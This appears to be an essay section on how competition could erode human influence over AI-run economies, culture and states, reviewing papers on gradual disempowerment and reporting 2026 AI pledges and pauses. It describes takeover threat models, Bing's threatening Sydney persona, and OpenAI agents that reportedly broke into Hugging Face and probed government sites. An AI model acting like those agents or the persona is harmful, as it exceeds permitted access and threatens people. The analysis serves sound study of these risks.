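1. The advantage stays the same however common the fast growers become. If it shrank steadily as they spread and reached zero when they made up half the population, they would never get beyond half.
2. Their successors keep the same values. If one successor in a hundred dropped them each period, growth would be multiplied by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and the advantage would be gone.
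3. The extra growth comes from the values themselves, and not from a method that people with other values could copy.
4. Nobody interferes. A tax that took just under 1 per cent of the fast growers' holdings each period, and gave nothing back to them, would cancel the advantage.
5. A small share is a real loss. If the slower group grew by 2 per cent a period, then after 924 periods it would own nearly 90 million times what it had at the start, although its share had fallen to 1 per cent.

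The fifth assumption may not hold in the short run, but it is hard to doubt in the long run, because nothing can grow by 2 per cent a year for nine centuries on one planet. Once land and energy run short, one group can have more only if another has less.

### What ties institutions to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI system tried to seize it. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well mostly because they could not run without people. Voting, strikes and boycotts also help, but may matter less than the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The importance of that need is hard to see because no society has ever been without it.

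In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national income, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she can pay them, mainly with money she earns by doing work that other people need. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, she loses her income and with it her influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. If the model is right, rising wages would not mean that workers were safe.

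They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people live well on dividends or state payments while a growing part of the economy serves machines. In the absolute kind, automated firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities, even though entertainment has become almost free.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Judges and frightened neighbours kept the belief in witches' sabbats going, and a practice that ruined all its followers would have disappeared with them. This dependence limited the harm an idea could do. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

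States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which are funded by oil and so need their citizens less. This comparison is the closest they have to a test, and the evidence is mixed. Several oil states are harsh autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Perhaps dependence on citizens helps create good institutions but matters less for keeping them.

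Pensioners are also a difficult case for the argument. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, because pensioners vote and workers expect to retire. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still depend on human workers, and that nobody knows how long voters would keep their power if that changed. That is a fair answer, but it also means that historical evidence can't settle the matter.

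The usual remedy for a failing institution is to use another, but the paper's most original point is that this can reduce people's influence over the second. Suppose that AI puts most people out of work and the government supports them from a tax on AI companies. People would have an income again, but they would depend on the state for it just as the state stopped depending on them for tax revenue. Automated companies would also have money to spend on lobbying against the tax.

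Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI systems control, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries have more reason to evade a limit the more profit it costs them. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their paper supports its argument with analogies and gives no estimate of how likely the process is or how fast it would happen.

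### Would people notice?

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) defines the term as a process in which AI systems displace the ways that communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise what has happened. The paper builds on the difference between losing a job, which people notice, and a change in their tastes and beliefs, which may not feel like a loss.

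He describes three ways this could happen. AI systems may produce most of the stories, songs and pictures that people see. They may select which ones reach people, as recommendation systems already do. And they may replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers the last the most profound.

The paper contains no new data, and the evidence it cites is uneven. One study found that readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. Another found that AI help with messages affects people's language and relationships. These studies support the claim that AI can take part in culture, but they don't show that people are losing control of it.

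Sahoo's main example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes threatening character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Journalists and users published their conversations with it, which made the text available for training later models. As Kulveit and colleagues had reported, other companies' models would readily imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is good evidence that a pattern of machine behaviour can pass through human culture and back into machines, but poor evidence of capture as Sahoo defines it. Sydney was widely noticed, people spread the story because it fascinated them, and companies changed their models to suppress it.

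He also claims that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and changed election results, but supports this with two works from 2014, before most of the events in question. Later experiments suggest weaker effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that replacing the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election had no detectable effect on users' political polarisation. A 2025 study by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, however, found that showing users of X fewer hostile political posts made them feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

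The idea that capture conceals itself could make claims of capture impossible to disprove, because complaints about AI culture would count as evidence of harm and contentment as evidence of deeper harm. Godfrey-Smith warned about this kind of reasoning in biology. Sahoo partly avoids the problem by proposing an index of human influence on culture, which others could measure whether or not anyone complains. One component is the share of people's social time spent with other people. Someone who spends 30 hours a week with friends and 10 with a chatbot scores 30/40, or 0.75. But she would get the same score if the chatbot had replaced only television, so the index can fall even when people spend as much time together as before.

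Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies, chosen partly by lot, to set binding rules for such products before companies release them. He offers short proofs that this would work, but he calls them "not empirical claims", and their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. For example, he proves that a new kind of product does no harm through its release while the rules forbid releasing it.

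He admits that an assembly might freely choose a culture in which AI plays a large part, which would not necessarily be capture. A better test of capture is whether people would still endorse their new preferences after learning where they came from. For example, someone who prefers a chatbot's company might learn that its makers had tuned it to keep her talking. She might then wish she had never started talking to it, or she might not mind.

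### Races and unequal contests

Alexander's fish farmers all want to stop polluting the lake without losing money to cheats. Because competition leaves every one of them worse off, they all have a reason to agree to stop. The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people too often confuse this sort of problem with a harder one, in which some competitors' values put them at a disadvantage and their rivals have no reason to agree to anything.

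Arms races are the standard example of the first problem. In 1922 the leading naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships, because each preferred that they all have small fleets rather than large ones. The treaty saved them a lot of money for over a decade. Japan then decided that the limits no longer suited it, and they lapsed at the end of 1936. Coordination can work without a world government, but it lasts only while the parties prefer it to the race and can check on one another.

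Carlsmith's harder problem concerns what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that good values bring no competitive disadvantage because those who hold them can copy whatever works for their rivals. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness and a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips both need energy and materials first. They can gather these the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them.

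The assumption fails if a rival values the competition itself. Carlsmith imagined "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while even the paperclip machine would want to keep it for paperclips. The locusts would therefore refuse a treaty against burning galaxies that the paperclip machine would sign, because it would forbid what they want to do.

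More ordinary differences could have similar effects. A group that refuses to lie or to use torture has fewer strategies available. A group that stops to think about whether its plans are right may be beaten by a faster rival. People also need food, clean air and protection. Suppose that two equally rich groups of AI systems earn a return of 10 per cent in each period. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a tenth of its return on keeping people alive, so it grows by 9 per cent. The second group's share of the total would fall from a half to 1 per cent in about 500 periods. It could match its rival by delaying that spending, but people would still need food in the meantime.

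Carlsmith acknowledged a weakness in his argument: some conceivable values would beat his own, but this doesn't show that a rival with those values will ever exist. Locusts would also gain little from arriving at others' borders in large numbers if physics allows whoever first reaches a region of space to defend it with few resources. He also thought a world of locusts might be less empty than it sounds, since building spaceships takes intelligence, and intelligence may bring consciousness. Unlike the accelerationists, he did not find this reassuring enough to leave the competition unchecked. He thought the best futures would require people to prevent some kinds of competition altogether, which is far more drastic than signing a treaty.

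His distinction also clarifies the argument between Critch and Christiano. Carlsmith thought that people will almost certainly lose the competition for work, but that their values need not lose influence as a result. Parents who hire a guard don't have to be stronger than a burglar, as long as the guard does what they want. If AI systems serve people that faithfully, the remaining danger is that serving people uses resources, and that systems that don't spend resources this way grow faster.

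### Cooperation as a product of competition

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave a more hopeful account of competition at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He argued that ruthless competition can produce more than a drive to grow, because it produced humans, who love their friends. People who work together can beat people who fight alone, so selection favoured affection and loyalty, as well as the anger that makes people punish cheats. Societies then turned these feelings into ideas such as justice and duty.

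He also doubted that one kind of agent would take over. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet they include many species. When one species becomes common, others gain by preying on it or exploiting its weaknesses, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It contradicts the first assumption in the growth calculation, that an advantage stays the same however far it spreads. But it protects diversity rather than any particular species, and people want a future that includes them as well as being diverse.

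Millidge did not claim that competition always leads to cooperation. He named six conditions, and thought that AI might change nearly all of them:

| Condition | Why it supports human values | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can restrain any one member | One system might become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from working together | Each side has something to offer | Systems with one narrow goal each may find little to trade |
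| Cheating is possible, but others can stop it | Many values exist to discourage cheating | Systems that can read one another's internal states might make cheating impossible, and those values unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Systems may remember far more than people do |
| Good communication | Partners can make and adjust agreements | Systems could exchange internal states directly |
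| Limited computing power | Nobody can work out every case, so people follow rules such as "do not steal" | A powerful enough system could work out when stealing pays |

Simple game theory shows how the conditions work. Suppose that two partners each get 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and that one who cheats while the other cooperates gets 5. A partner who has been cheated never cooperates with the cheat again. If the chance of another round is always 90 per cent, a partner who keeps cooperating can expect 30 points in all, and one who cheats from the start can expect 14. If the chance is only 20 per cent, cooperating brings 3.75 points and cheating 5.25. With these payoffs, cooperating brings more points than cheating when the chance of another round is above 50 per cent.

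The same calculation explains why cooperation among AI systems might leave people out. Suppose a person has so little to offer that an AI system gets only 1.1 points from cooperating with her, but could still get 5 by taking her property. Cooperating is then the better choice only if the chance of another round is above 97.5 per cent. The system could be consistently honest with its equals and still gain more by taking her property.

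Readers of Millidge's published talk raised this objection and pointed to how people treat other animals, which have little power to bargain. One added that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world of companies with nobody in it would be worthless. Someone who appears to be Millidge largely agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but that cooperation need not include humans or lead to values people would recognise as good.

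Another reader distinguished caring about a friend from finding the friendship useful. Someone who only finds it useful will give it up when it no longer helps them, and a clever agent will notice at once when that happens. Millidge had treated values as rules of thumb that save calculation, much as, in Heylighen's account, taste saves an animal from testing each berry. But people who love their friends don't drop them on learning that the friendship is no longer useful. If human affection lasts because evolution made it an end in itself, AI systems that merely learn to cooperate may never acquire anything like it.

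These objections weaken Millidge's practical advice less than his account of history. He wants developers to align as many AI systems as possible, even if to somewhat different values, because a majority of decent systems would have good reason to unite against a dangerous one. This could help against an occasional rogue system, but it would help less against a slow change in which every system, decent or not, faces the same pressure to spend less on people.

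### The price of holding competition back

Bostrom's singleton would solve both of Carlsmith's problems, since a world authority could enforce treaties and forbid anyone to create locusts. To do so, it would have to monitor every laboratory and data centre, and perhaps limit how fast anyone could grow, arm or settle new places. Carlsmith found this frightening too. The authority might turn out to be a tyranny, or an incompetent monopoly that suppresses anyone who could do better, rather than the wise and restrained one that its proponents imagine.

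Even a well-meaning authority could make its mistakes permanent. The founders of the United States forbade Congress to ban the import of slaves before 1808, and protected that clause against amendment until the same year. Congress then banned the imports from the first day it could. If the founders had set no end date and been able to prevent any later change, the clause might have bound Americans forever. People who design rules for AI are probably making moral mistakes too, without knowing what they are.

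Competition also lets people discover mistakes by comparison. In 1948 Stalin's government banned genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biology suffered for well over a decade. Geneticists elsewhere carried on, and their results made Lysenko's failure harder and harder to deny. If a world government had imposed the same ban, there would have been no foreign geneticists to expose the mistake. Hanson's fear of a single drifting world culture applies even more strongly to a single authority that can stop others from leaving it.

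These drawbacks are a reason to restrict particular ways of competing and leave the rest alone. Sports federations ban certain drugs without deciding who should win, and most states have given up chemical weapons but kept their armies. Similar rules for AI could forbid building systems whose only aim is to acquire resources, or require outside inspection of the most powerful systems. Enforcing such rules also concentrates some power, but the rules can have end dates, and several bodies can share the enforcement. They would not stop the slow pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no single act that a rule could forbid causes those pressures. To resist them, people would have to keep changing the rules as they learn more, which requires keeping enough power to do so.

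### Pledges and pauses in 2026

AI companies have already faced a version of the fish farmers' choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

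There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the new condition requires a pause only when pausing would put the company at the least disadvantage. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so if every company adopted the same condition, none of them would have to pause. We would expect this change from the theory of races, although we can't tell from one company's decision how strong the pressure is on the others.

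However, OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training since July without waiting for the other to agree. That month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks.

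On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) lists its three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The other two are harder because no company can take them by itself. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026).

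OpenAI went further later that month. It paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its rivals did not pause. Anthropic released a new Claude model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced a new Gemini model on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a halt, so the Claude release did not contradict him, but it shows how little the pace had changed.

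These pauses are evidence that companies can stop under competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks. They stopped after their own systems had broken into other people's computers or failed safety tests, which exposed the companies to lawsuits, investigations and lost trust. A gradual loss of human influence would come without such a warning, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

Governments could make restraint apply to everyone, as Britain did with its speed limit, but they have not yet done so. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (September 2026) described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of its provisions limits the speed of AI development, and Trump had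 said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Their next exchange is due by November.
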